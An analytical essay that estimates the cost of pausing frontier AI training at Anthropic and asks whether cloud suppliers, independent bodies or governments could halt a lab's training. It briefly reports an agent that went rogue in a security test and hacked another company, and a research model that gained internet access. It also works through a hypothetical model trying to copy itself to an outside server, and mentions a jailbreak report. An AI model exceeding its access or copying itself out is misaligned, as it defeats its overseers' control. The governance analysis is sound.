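A serious problem might call for all of these at once. But a lab worried only about a model still in training has no reason to withdraw the older models its customers use, so most pauses should cost much less than a complete shutdown.

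### How to count the cost

A simple account of the cost has five parts:

cost of a pause = payments for idle machines − value of other work the machines do + lost revenue + lost lead + capacity the lab cannot get back

The lost lead is the later revenue and influence that a lab gives up because its competitors have moved ahead.

To avoid counting the same loss twice, the calculation below counts lost revenue for machines that serve customers and rent for research machines. A lab that withdraws a model usually still pays for the machines that ran it, but it would have paid for them anyway, so adding their rent to the lost revenue would overstate the loss. Research machines bring in no revenue directly, so their rent is the best simple measure of what the lost research was worth. The lab presumably valued the research at least that highly, or it would not have rented the machines. The lost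 lead covers only the value of the research beyond what it cost.

How long a lab could keep paying its bills is a separate question that depends on the rent for all its machines, as well as salaries and other costs.

### How Anthropic divides its computing power

Herrera and Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026, $9.7 billion for future models and $2.4 billion for serving customers, add up to $12.1 billion. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a much lower total for all of Anthropic's compute in the same six months, so the $9.7 billion cannot be compute alone. It is probably the company's whole research and development budget, including salaries.

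The other published figures agree with one another. Serving costs of $2.4 billion would be about 27% of the $8.945 billion total, and Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) put the share spent on serving customers at less than a third. The same costs would leave a margin of 85% on first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, which matches the figure in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

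That leaves about 73% of the computing bill for other work, mostly research. This share is approximate because the $2.4 billion may include costs other than computing, such as payment fees, and Anthropic may count the cost of serving free users elsewhere.

If the split was the same in the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $7.2 billion of its $9.9 billion computing bill on research and $2.6 billion on serving customers. If serving costs instead grew in line with revenue, they were about $2.5 billion, which is nearly the same.

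### A 90-day pause

The estimates for 90 days rest on these assumptions:

- The pause lasts one quarter. The third quarter had 92 days, which makes the results about 2% too high.
- Without a pause, Anthropic would have earned $16,956 million and spent $9,863 million on compute and infrastructure, as it did in the third quarter of 2026.
- Research takes 73% of the computing bill.
- No supplier reduces its charges.
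- A halt to training stops all other research too. This overstates the cost, since much research does not involve training a frontier model.

Under these assumptions, a training pause would cost Anthropic $7.2 billion in payments for research machines. If Anthropic used the machines for other work worth half the rent, the cost would fall to $3.6 billion.

Half is a guess, and there are reasons to go higher or lower. Each dollar that Anthropic spent on serving customers in the third quarter supported about $6.40 of revenue. At that rate, it could earn an extra $3.6 billion by switching only 8% of its research machines to serving customers. But Anthropic could have done that without a pause, and it chose to keep the machines for research. Either few more customers were willing to pay, or it valued the research more than the extra revenue. Safety research might be a better use for most of the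 machines, and a lab that paused to do that research might value their time almost as much as before.

The cost of halting internal use of AI models depends on how much they help. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on staff in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026), and about $8.9 billion on staff and research computers combined. If AI makes this spending twice as productive, a 90-day halt would waste half of it, or about $4.5 billion. If AI adds only 10%, the halt would waste about $0.8 billion. Both estimates are somewhat too high because they include staff who don't do research.

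Withdrawing every Claude model would be far more expensive. Anthropic would lose $17.0 billion of revenue, although it could recover up to $2.6 billion by using its serving machines for research. If it also halted research, the loss would be $24.2 billion before counting any other use of the machines.

A lab would be more likely to withdraw only its newest model. If that model brought in 40% of Anthropic's revenue, and customers moved half of that spending to older Claude models, Anthropic would lose 20% of its revenue, or about $3.4 billion over 90 days. The 40% and the half are invented, but they show how much the loss depends on whether customers will accept an older model.

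Anthropic could afford even a complete shutdown of this length. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, including $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for donation matching and $1.1 billion of pay in shares. The remaining $14.4 billion is about 11% of the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. This figure excludes equipment purchases and doesn't subtract costs that would stop along with sales, such as the fees Anthropic pays cloud companies.

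### Why a year is so much worse

Anthropic's computing bill is rising steeply. Cape Fear Advisors report that in its 2 November filing, the company expected to pay about $69.8 billion on its existing commitments in the year to September 2027, compared with $39.5 billion for a year at its third-quarter rate. Machines left idle by a pause would therefore cost Anthropic more in 2027 than in 2026. Anthropic raised the $69.8 billion figure to $70.7 billion on 10 November, which would barely change the estimates below.

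The revenue at stake is also growing, though nobody knows how fast. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that revenue over the four quarters after September 2026 would total $81.7 billion if growth slowed sharply, or $193.6 billion if it continued at the third quarter's pace of about 47% a quarter.

The table compares the two lengths of pause. Its figures for a year-long training pause are based on the assumptions that research still takes 73% of the computing bill and that Anthropic's revenue stays at its third-quarter level.

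| What Anthropic halts | Length | Payments for idle research machines | Revenue lost during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and other research | 90 days | $7.2 billion | none |
| Training and other research | one year | about $51 billion | $14 billion to $126 billion |
| All research and all released models | 90 days | $7.2 billion | $17.0 billion |
| All research and all released models | one year | about $51 billion | $82 billion to $194 billion |

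The last two columns overlap in the year-long cases, because some of the research would have produced revenue within the year. Adding them would give too high a total.

A 90-day training pause could also reduce revenue after it ended. If it delayed Anthropic's growth by exactly one quarter, the company would give up about $62 billion of revenue over the following year at the faster pace, or about $6 billion on the slower path if growth was steady. Both figures assume that all growth comes from new models. Much of it probably comes from businesses finding more uses for the models they already have, so a short delay might do less harm. It would do more harm if customers left for a competitor's better model during the delay.

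Anthropic's contracts with its customers offer little protection. Kahn reported that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use. In June, the company had about $10.8 billion of undelivered contracted business, equal to roughly two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Customers with a minimum commitment might refuse to pay for a model they could not use. After 90 days without Claude, many would have rebuilt their products around ChatGPT or Gemini and might not want to switch back.

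A year without revenue would cost Anthropic about $70 billion for computing and perhaps $18 billion for everything else. That would leave roughly $44 billion of the $131.9 billion it held in September, not counting what it raised in its public share offering. Its commitments average about $117 billion a year after that, so it could not survive a second year without new money or easier terms. A training pause would use only about $20 billion of its cash in the first year if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level.

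### How contract terms change the cost

A take-or-pay contract makes a paused lab pay for machines it is not using, but it also keeps them reserved, so the lab can resume work the day the pause ends. Google and Amazon cannot end their contracts with Anthropic just because it has paused training.

Such a contract may also let a lab catch up later. Anthropic's deal with Amazon sets a minimum for the whole contract rather than a fixed amount for each day. If Anthropic used less in one quarter and more in later ones, it could still reach the minimum without wasting money. This would work less well if Anthropic has also reserved particular machines, since it would probably have to pay for those while they stood idle.

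A short notice period lets a lab leave its contract, but 90 days' notice saves no money if the pause lasts only 90 days. If Anthropic began such a pause in April 2027, after SpaceX's locked periods had ended, and gave notice on the first day, it would still pay $9.3 billion for the three months. It would then lose the machines just as it wanted to restart.

In a year-long pause, a lab that gave notice at once would save about nine months' rent, or $28 billion. But a lab rarely knows at the start how long a safety problem will take to fix. Each day it waited before giving notice would add about $100 million to the bill. Giving notice too early could leave it without machines.

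Short-term compute also costs more than similar capacity under a long contract. Assume it costs 50% more, and that the lab could rent the same machines again after a pause. Twelve months on the long contract would then cost the same as eight on the short one, so over a year the short contract would be cheaper only if the lab went more than four months without paying rent. If the lab had to give three months' notice, it would still pay for the first three months of a pause, so the pause would have to last more than seven months. With a smaller price difference, a shorter pause would be enough.

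Dina reports that Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper capacity from Anthropic Direct. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to give up the SpaceX contracts first. After the switch, each idle chip would waste less money, but Anthropic would have fewer contracts it could leave during a long pause.

Zinner found that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later, the share had fallen to 55% of revenue, because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity it had committed to in advance. Withdrawing a model would raise that share, since revenue would fall while the payments continued.

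A long pause could also endanger computing capacity that has not been built yet. Some of Anthropic's suppliers have to borrow before they can build, and lenders care whether Anthropic will be able to pay its rent. Anthropic warned investors that if financing becomes unavailable, capacity it has contracted for might arrive late, cost more or never arrive. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. If Lambda, another neocloud, does not secure a lease on a building, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it will end.

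### What changes when the supplier is a rival

Most of these costs would arise with any supplier. CoreWeave would charge for idle chips just as Google does, and losing Claude would disrupt customers just as much if it ran in a neocloud's data centre.

A lab that owned its chips would also lose money by leaving them idle. It would already have paid for them, they would lose value while unused, and it would save only some electricity. But nobody could take the chips back, and the lab could rent them out until it needed them, much as SpaceX did when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. A lab that rents its chips can do this only if its contract allows it to sublet.

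Renting from a neocloud might even make it harder to recover capacity after a long pause. Google can build data centres with its own money, while Nscale and Lambda depend more on lenders, who might become reluctant to lend. If the paused lab gave up its machines, the neocloud could also rent them to a competitor such as OpenAI, which already uses CoreWeave.

Unlike other suppliers, a rival can gain customers from the pause. If Anthropic withdrew Claude, Google would still be entitled to minimum payments from Anthropic. Google would also spend less on electricity because the machines would be idle, and some of Claude's customers would move to Gemini. CoreWeave would save on electricity too, but it has no model to sell to those customers.

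Rivalry also discourages a lab from saving money by handing the machines back for three months and not paying for them. During a shortage, a supplier might gladly agree to this. A neocloud would rent the machines to whichever customer wanted them, but Google or SpaceX could immediately use them to train the next Gemini or Grok. Anthropic would then be speeding up a competitor to afford its own pause, and might reasonably prefer to pay for idle machines.

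SpaceX could also take its machines back during a pause. It could probably tell from the site's power use if Anthropic had stopped using them. As long as Anthropic kept paying rent, SpaceX would have little financial reason to complain. It would have a better reason to give notice if Grok needed the chips, and a pause would be a good time to catch up with Claude.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted training twice in the second half of the year. Axios reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November account, reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The models the public was using stayed available during both pauses, so the pauses did not test how many customers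 a lab would lose by withdrawing them.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft give a rough idea of how much research capacity the September pause could have affected. They came to $10 billion in the quarter that ended that month, including revenue-share payments, or about $1.2 billion for every 11 days. If half of this paid for research, as Epoch AI estimated for all of OpenAI's compute in 2025, the pause affected at most about $600 million of research capacity at Microsoft. It covered only the most capable models, so the real figure there was probably much lower. The estimate excludes the computing power OpenAI rents from Oracle, Amazon and others.

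The pause probably did not reduce what OpenAI owed Microsoft. OpenAI committed to spend a total of $250 billion on Azure, so it can later make up any spending it missed during the eleven-day pause. It could also have reduced the waste by using the idle machines for ChatGPT or for research outside the pause.

Anthropic's experience in June was closer to a withdrawal. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company take its two most advanced models offline, as Lawfare described in October. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The order gave Anthropic no obvious way out of its contracts with Google and Amazon, but the company could use their machines to run older Claude models, which remained available.

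The withdrawal had no obvious effect on Anthropic's accounts. It covered 19 of the second quarter's 91 days, yet revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion, and the company made an operating profit of $974 million. These results are only limited evidence that a pause does little financial harm, however. Losing 20% of its revenue for those 19 days, as in the example above, would have cost Anthropic about $480 million, too little to notice in a quarter of such rapid growth. Anthropic had also launched Claude Fable 5, presumably one of the two models, only three days before the order, so few customers could have come to depend on it.

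Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before. The withdrawal may have sent a few customers elsewhere, but there are other explanations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) blames a period when Claude's practical quality slipped relative to its competitors, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

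All three interruptions were much shorter than SpaceX's 90-day notice period. They suggest that a large lab can stop some of its work for two or three weeks without serious financial trouble. They are weak evidence about what would happen if a supplier took the machines back, or if customers had months to get used to a competitor's products.

### Anthropic's position on slowing down alone

According to a summary of the prospectus by the commentator Mowshowitz, Anthropic does not intend to slow its frontier development by itself. In his reading, it would let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for others, but it thinks other steps to slow AI progress would have to cover the whole industry. He also thinks the company understates to investors its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

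Anthropic may soon face a decision about slowing down. In its amended prospectus, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Rijo reports that the threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and that reaching it would trigger extra safety rules. Those rules need not include a pause.

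Pausing internal use would be especially expensive at that point. If Claude had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, giving it up would halve that speed, as in the $4.5 billion example. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI learns to improve its own successors. On his reading, the company believes its survival depends on the same progress that triggers the extra rules.

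Anthropic can legally accept such a cost because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Outside shareholders hold a minority of the votes, so they could not easily overrule a pause.

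On September's figures, Anthropic could halt all its research for 90 days and still hold well over $100 billion, so money is not a convincing reason to rule out a pause of a few months. Its case against pausing alone has to rest mainly on losing its lead. If OpenAI, Google and SpaceX kept training, less careful companies might build the most capable models in the meantime, leaving Anthropic with less influence over the industry. This argument is serious, but it is also convenient for a company that has told investors it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

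The argument is weaker for a short pause to fix a specific fault. A lab that stops for two weeks loses little ground, and it might lose more if it kept going and the fault caused an accident. The argument is stronger for an open-ended pause meant to slow the whole field, because competitors would use the time to catch up with a lab that paused alone. If all the labs paused together, each would lose much less ground but would still owe rent on its idle machines.

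## Suppliers as a check on a rival's safety

If a lab will not pause its training, the company that owns the computers it uses could stop the work. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, implied that the company would pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from that June. But a supplier that builds its own models would benefit from its customer's pause, so outsiders might doubt its motives even if the danger was real.

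### What a supplier can stop

A cloud company can switch off a customer's machines without the customer's help. Few other outsiders could halt a training run so quickly. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud's AI business, said in Roytburg's *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (2026) that whoever controls the data centre "really does control the application of artificial intelligence right now". He was discussing Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, after Musk had said he could reclaim the machines if Claude harmed humanity.

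A supplier may also notice some dangers before anyone else. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test and triggered a hack of the AI start-up Hugging Face (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). An attack like that leaves traces in network records, and a supplier could block the connection without understanding the model.

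A supplier can cut off access only to its own machines. A large training run needs its chips close together, so the supplier hosting the run can stop it, but the lab could restart from a saved copy if it found enough chips elsewhere. If one supplier cut off a released model that runs on several clouds, the model would keep running on the others.

A supplier may also find it hard to stop one model without stopping the others. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judged in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies could easily cut off a whole account, but could not single out a dangerous model without looking at the customer's code or data. A supplier worried about one Claude model might therefore have to cut off people using the others.

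### Proposals for oversight through suppliers

Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to do for AI roughly what banks do against money laundering. Banks check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious payments, following rules the government writes. In the same way, cloud companies would protect models from theft, record how much computing power each large customer used, check this against what the customer had declared, and cut off customers who broke the law.

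For example, a lab that wanted enough chips for a very large training run might first have to show the supplier that it had notified the government. If a lab claimed to be training several small models but its usage looked like one large run, the supplier would ask for an explanation and could refer the case to a regulator. Labs could still try to hide a large run by splitting it among suppliers, so the suppliers would need to share some of their records.

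Heim and colleagues considered these checks feasible for large training runs. Checking whether a lab had run a particular safety test would be much harder, because the supplier would need access to the lab's code or data. Confidential computing might eventually let a lab prove that it had run the test without revealing anything else.

An earlier proposal, Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), suggested that companies might also have to keep such records on their own AI computing. This matters when the supplier is a rival, because otherwise Google would report on Anthropic's training runs but not on Gemini's.

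Little of this is law in the United States.

| Measure | What it covers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | developers report very large training runs; cloud companies report those of foreign customers | revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department's customer-identification rule, 2024 | cloud companies verify foreign customers and report their large training runs | proposed; not final when the order behind it ended |
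| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | cloud companies may report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries | introduced as a bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | developers keep a way to shut down their most powerful systems; the government can order a shutdown | still a bill in late November 2026 |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | exporters need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that serve certain foreign companies | in force since 19 November |

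The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was mainly about foreign hackers who rent American computers, but it had a section on large AI training runs. The Cloud Security Act is also about foreign customers. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes reporting under the act as voluntary.

The one measure in force has the same focus. The Commerce Department said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that exemption. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau, China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

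Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that accounts for numerical precision. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, which score about 15,800 each. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The rule depends on where a customer is based, regardless of what it is training, so Google and SpaceX can keep renting computing power to Anthropic without checking whether its next model is safe.

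A reporting rule for American labs would also need a better threshold than the one in the 2023 order, which was 10²⁶ operations for most models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. His figures appear in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Suppliers that reported only the runs above the old threshold would have missed most of those models.

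### When suppliers can suspend a customer

Cloud companies do not need a new law to suspend a customer, because their standard contracts already let them. The standard terms of the three largest differ mainly in how much warning they give:

- Amazon has long reserved the right to suspend a service as soon as it gives notice, if a customer's use threatens security or could expose Amazon to legal liability.
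- Google usually gives a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy, but can act immediately if its network or other customers are at risk.
- Microsoft promises reasonable notice unless it believes it must act at once, and says it will suspend no more of the service than necessary.

SpaceX's summary of its contracts with Anthropic mentions only ordinary termination on 90 days' notice. Large customers also negotiate their own terms, so Anthropic and OpenAI may have more protection than the standard contracts offer.

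These terms mainly cover illegal activity, attacks and damage to networks. They would suit a case where a model was breaking into other companies' computers, but they fit much less well when a supplier worries that a model still in training may become dangerous. Heim and colleagues suggest that suppliers could add safety rules for AI development to their terms and enforce them without waiting for governments. But if Google wrote such rules for Anthropic, it could choose requirements that Gemini already met and Claude did not.

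### Why a rival is a poor judge

A supplier that stopped a competitor's training would give its own models time to catch up and might also get its chips back. Even an honest supplier could easily persuade itself that a competitor's model was more dangerous than its own.

A supplier would also know too little to judge whether a rival's model is safe. It can see that the lab is training something large, but most of the evidence about whether the model is dangerous is in the lab's own tests. Sharing those results with the supplier would show a competitor what the lab's next model could do.

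Amazon, one of Anthropic's suppliers, reportedly helped bring about the June withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Amazon's chief executive took a report of a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards, to the White House. At least six companies raised concerns with senior officials within a day. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

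Experts disagreed about how serious the problem was. The White House called the jailbreak very serious but kept its evidence classified. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first programme to reward people who report security flaws, reviewed a technical account and described "the model working as intended". The essay is a commentary written while the models were still offline, so its account of Amazon's role deserves some caution.

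If the account is right, Amazon told the government about a jailbreak that anyone with access to Claude could have found, and did so without using its control of the machines. The episode also suggests that a supplier will not always protect a customer it profits from, since Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic. But Anthropic's minimum payments continued during the withdrawal, so Amazon risked little of the rent Anthropic pays it.

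Heim and colleagues worry more that suppliers will be too lenient. They see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when a supplier and a lab have close financial ties, because both profit from fast progress. They suggest outside inspections, whistleblower protections and rules to keep suppliers independent of their customers. They would also consider using competition law to limit the partnerships.

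*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* extends this argument by considering who could impose a "governed pause". Such a pause would stop a lab from building its next model, take effect before release and follow a rule the lab had accepted in advance. The essay argues that compute partners cannot impose one because their contracts "are written around the brake never being pulled". Anthropic's suppliers are also among its largest investors, and they expect its spending to grow.

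The essay is largely right about Google, Amazon and Microsoft, none of which is known to have a contract that requires Anthropic to meet a safety standard before a training run. But it exaggerates how far the contracts prevent a pause. Anthropic could afford to halt its research for 90 days and could make up some of the missed spending later. SpaceX could slow Anthropic down by giving notice in 2027, but that would not be a governed pause, because SpaceX could leave for any reason and Anthropic could continue the same run on other machines.

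The essay presents the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, as a more promising check. Under a later version of the scaling policy, the Trust can demand outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz was less hopeful about the Trust after the prospectus appeared in October. By his reading, Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule it. He considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

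### Three ways to decide

One person can decide that the machines should be switched off and another can carry out the decision. The table compares three possible designs.

| | The supplier decides | An independent body decides and the supplier carries it out | The government gives the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the evidence | the supplier's managers | experts with confidential access to the lab's tests | officials, possibly using classified evidence |
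| Speed | minutes or hours | a few days, if the body already exists | as little as a day; longer if the lab gets a hearing first |
| Reach | the supplier's own machines | labs and suppliers that have signed up | every lab and supplier under the country's law |
| Main danger | the supplier acts for commercial reasons | the body lacks money, access or authority | officials act for political reasons |
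| What exists in the US | suspension and termination rights | no known body with this power over training | export controls, which officials used against Anthropic in June 2026 |

The AI Kill Switch Act would create a more specific version of the government design. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) says that developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted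 Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### A disputed warning

Suppose a lab is 60 days into a 90-day training run on 100,000 GPUs that it rents from a competitor. An engineer leaves the lab and tells the supplier that the model tried to copy itself to an outside server during a test. The lab replies that it designed the test to tempt the model into doing this, that the attempt failed and that training can safely continue. The supplier's records show a large transfer of data on the night of the test, which may have been a routine backup. At the price in Anthropic's first SpaceX contract, the lab pays about $13 million a day to rent the GPUs.

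**If the supplier decides**, it will probably ask for the test results, and the lab may refuse to show them to a competitor. The supplier would then have only a former employee's word and an ambiguous transfer as evidence. It could block the machines' outside connections and let the training continue, which would make copying much harder with little harm to the lab. If it stopped the whole run a month before releasing its own model, few people would believe it had acted for safety, and the lab might sue. If it did nothing, people could reasonably suspect it wanted to keep earning $13 million a day.

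If an independent body decides whether a run can continue, the lab saves a copy of the model and pauses the run, while the supplier blocks outside connections and preserves its records. The lab gives its test results to the body, which has three days to decide and tells the supplier only whether to restart the machines. The delay costs the lab about $38 million in rent. The contract should require the lab to keep paying that rent, so that the supplier loses nothing by passing on a warning. It should also forbid the supplier to use the idle chips for its own models, since otherwise every warning would give it free computing power.

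The experts may still disagree after three days, so the lab and supplier need to decide beforehand whether the run stops or continues in that case. The lab could also move the run to a supplier that has not joined the scheme.

**If the government decides**, it can prevent that by giving every supplier in the country the same order. But under the Kill Switch Act, the case might depend on what the lab intended. The lab could argue that it meant to provoke the copying, so the model did nothing unintended. Officials could reply that the lab meant to test the model, not to have it send anything outside. Lawyers might argue about this for weeks while the run finished.

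Export controls would be faster, but the lab might never see the evidence against it. A halt as long as Anthropic's 19-day withdrawal in June would cost the lab in this example about $240 million in rent. The lab would also have reason to question the government's motives if, like Anthropic, it had recently fought the Pentagon in court.

The independent body seems the best of the three for a dispute like this, because it can see the lab's evidence and does not compete with the lab. Suppliers could still act alone against an attack in progress, when three days would be too long to wait. Governments would still have to deal with labs that refused to join.

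### How rent affects the supplier's own models

Renting out chips makes it cheaper for a supplier to slow its own AI development. At the price Google pays SpaceX, about $8,400 per GPU per month, a company that used 100,000 GPUs for a three-month training run would give up roughly $2.5 billion in rent. If it cancelled the run for safety reasons and quickly found a tenant, it could earn that rent.

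The same prices make safety research look expensive. If an engineer used 1,000 GPUs for a month of safety tests, the company would give up $8.4 million.

SpaceX provides the best evidence that rent affects how a supplier uses its chips. IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, says that Musk made some engineers justify their GPU use every week and warned that he might fire people who wasted GPUs. In August, he briefly renamed a staff group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". He told employees that the most important thing was how much money each chip earned, according to *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026). *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk had sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, which makes images and video.

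None of these accounts suggests that SpaceX was slowing Grok for safety reasons. Musk was complaining that his engineers had fallen behind, and that kind of pressure may tempt people to skip safety tests. The reports do not show whether SpaceX did more or less safety testing as a result.

Slowing Grok's development may not slow AI progress overall, because the chips go to Anthropic, which builds stronger models. Anthropic's rent also encourages SpaceX to expand. In November, SpaceX announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas. Over the summer, it had also held talks about leasing capacity to Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

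Rental income also gives the supplier a stake in its customers' growth. The New York Times put the AI division's share of SpaceX's revenue at more than half, and most of that division's income is rent. SpaceX could tolerate a short pause in Anthropic's training as long as the rent kept coming. A lasting slowdown across the industry would hurt it much more, because customers would need fewer chips and could leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX would therefore have a financial reason to oppose strict limits on training, though no supplier is known to have opposed a safety rule to protect its rent.

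### Supply ties and a joint slowdown

In a joint slowdown, each lab would want proof that the others had stopped, and suppliers could provide some of it. Google could see whether Anthropic had shut down a large training run on the machines it rents from Google, and SpaceX could check for the same thing at Colossus.

But Anthropic could not see whether Google was still training Gemini. A fair agreement would need outside inspectors in Google's and SpaceX's data centres, including the parts those companies use themselves.

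A joint training pause would also send money from some competitors to others. Over 90 days, Anthropic would owe about $7 billion for idle research machines, much of it to Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Those companies could make the pause easier to accept by waiving part of the rent.

An agreement like that could get them into serious legal trouble. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices or output limits, and good intentions may not excuse them. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

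Chatbot subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, in a case filed on 18 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers argue that the companies' leaders in effect agreed to this by publicly supporting slower development. Similar public statements are not usually enough to prove an agreement. But these companies also have supply contracts with one another, which give their executives regular reasons to meet privately and discuss future capacity. A plaintiff could argue that those meetings were opportunities to agree on a slowdown too.

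Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that labs could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what companies may do.

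A supplier that enforces a limit set by the government would face much less legal risk than one that agrees on the limit with its competitors. Each lab can also slow down on its own, but with no assurance that the others will follow.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

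Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing its models' results on this measure and offering to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily manipulate it. He also thought the measure would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity score.

Suppliers could do little to enforce a limit based on perplexity, because measuring it requires running the model on a chosen set of texts. They could check a limit on computing power much more easily, since they can estimate how much a lab has used, but it would be a poorer guide to what a model can do.
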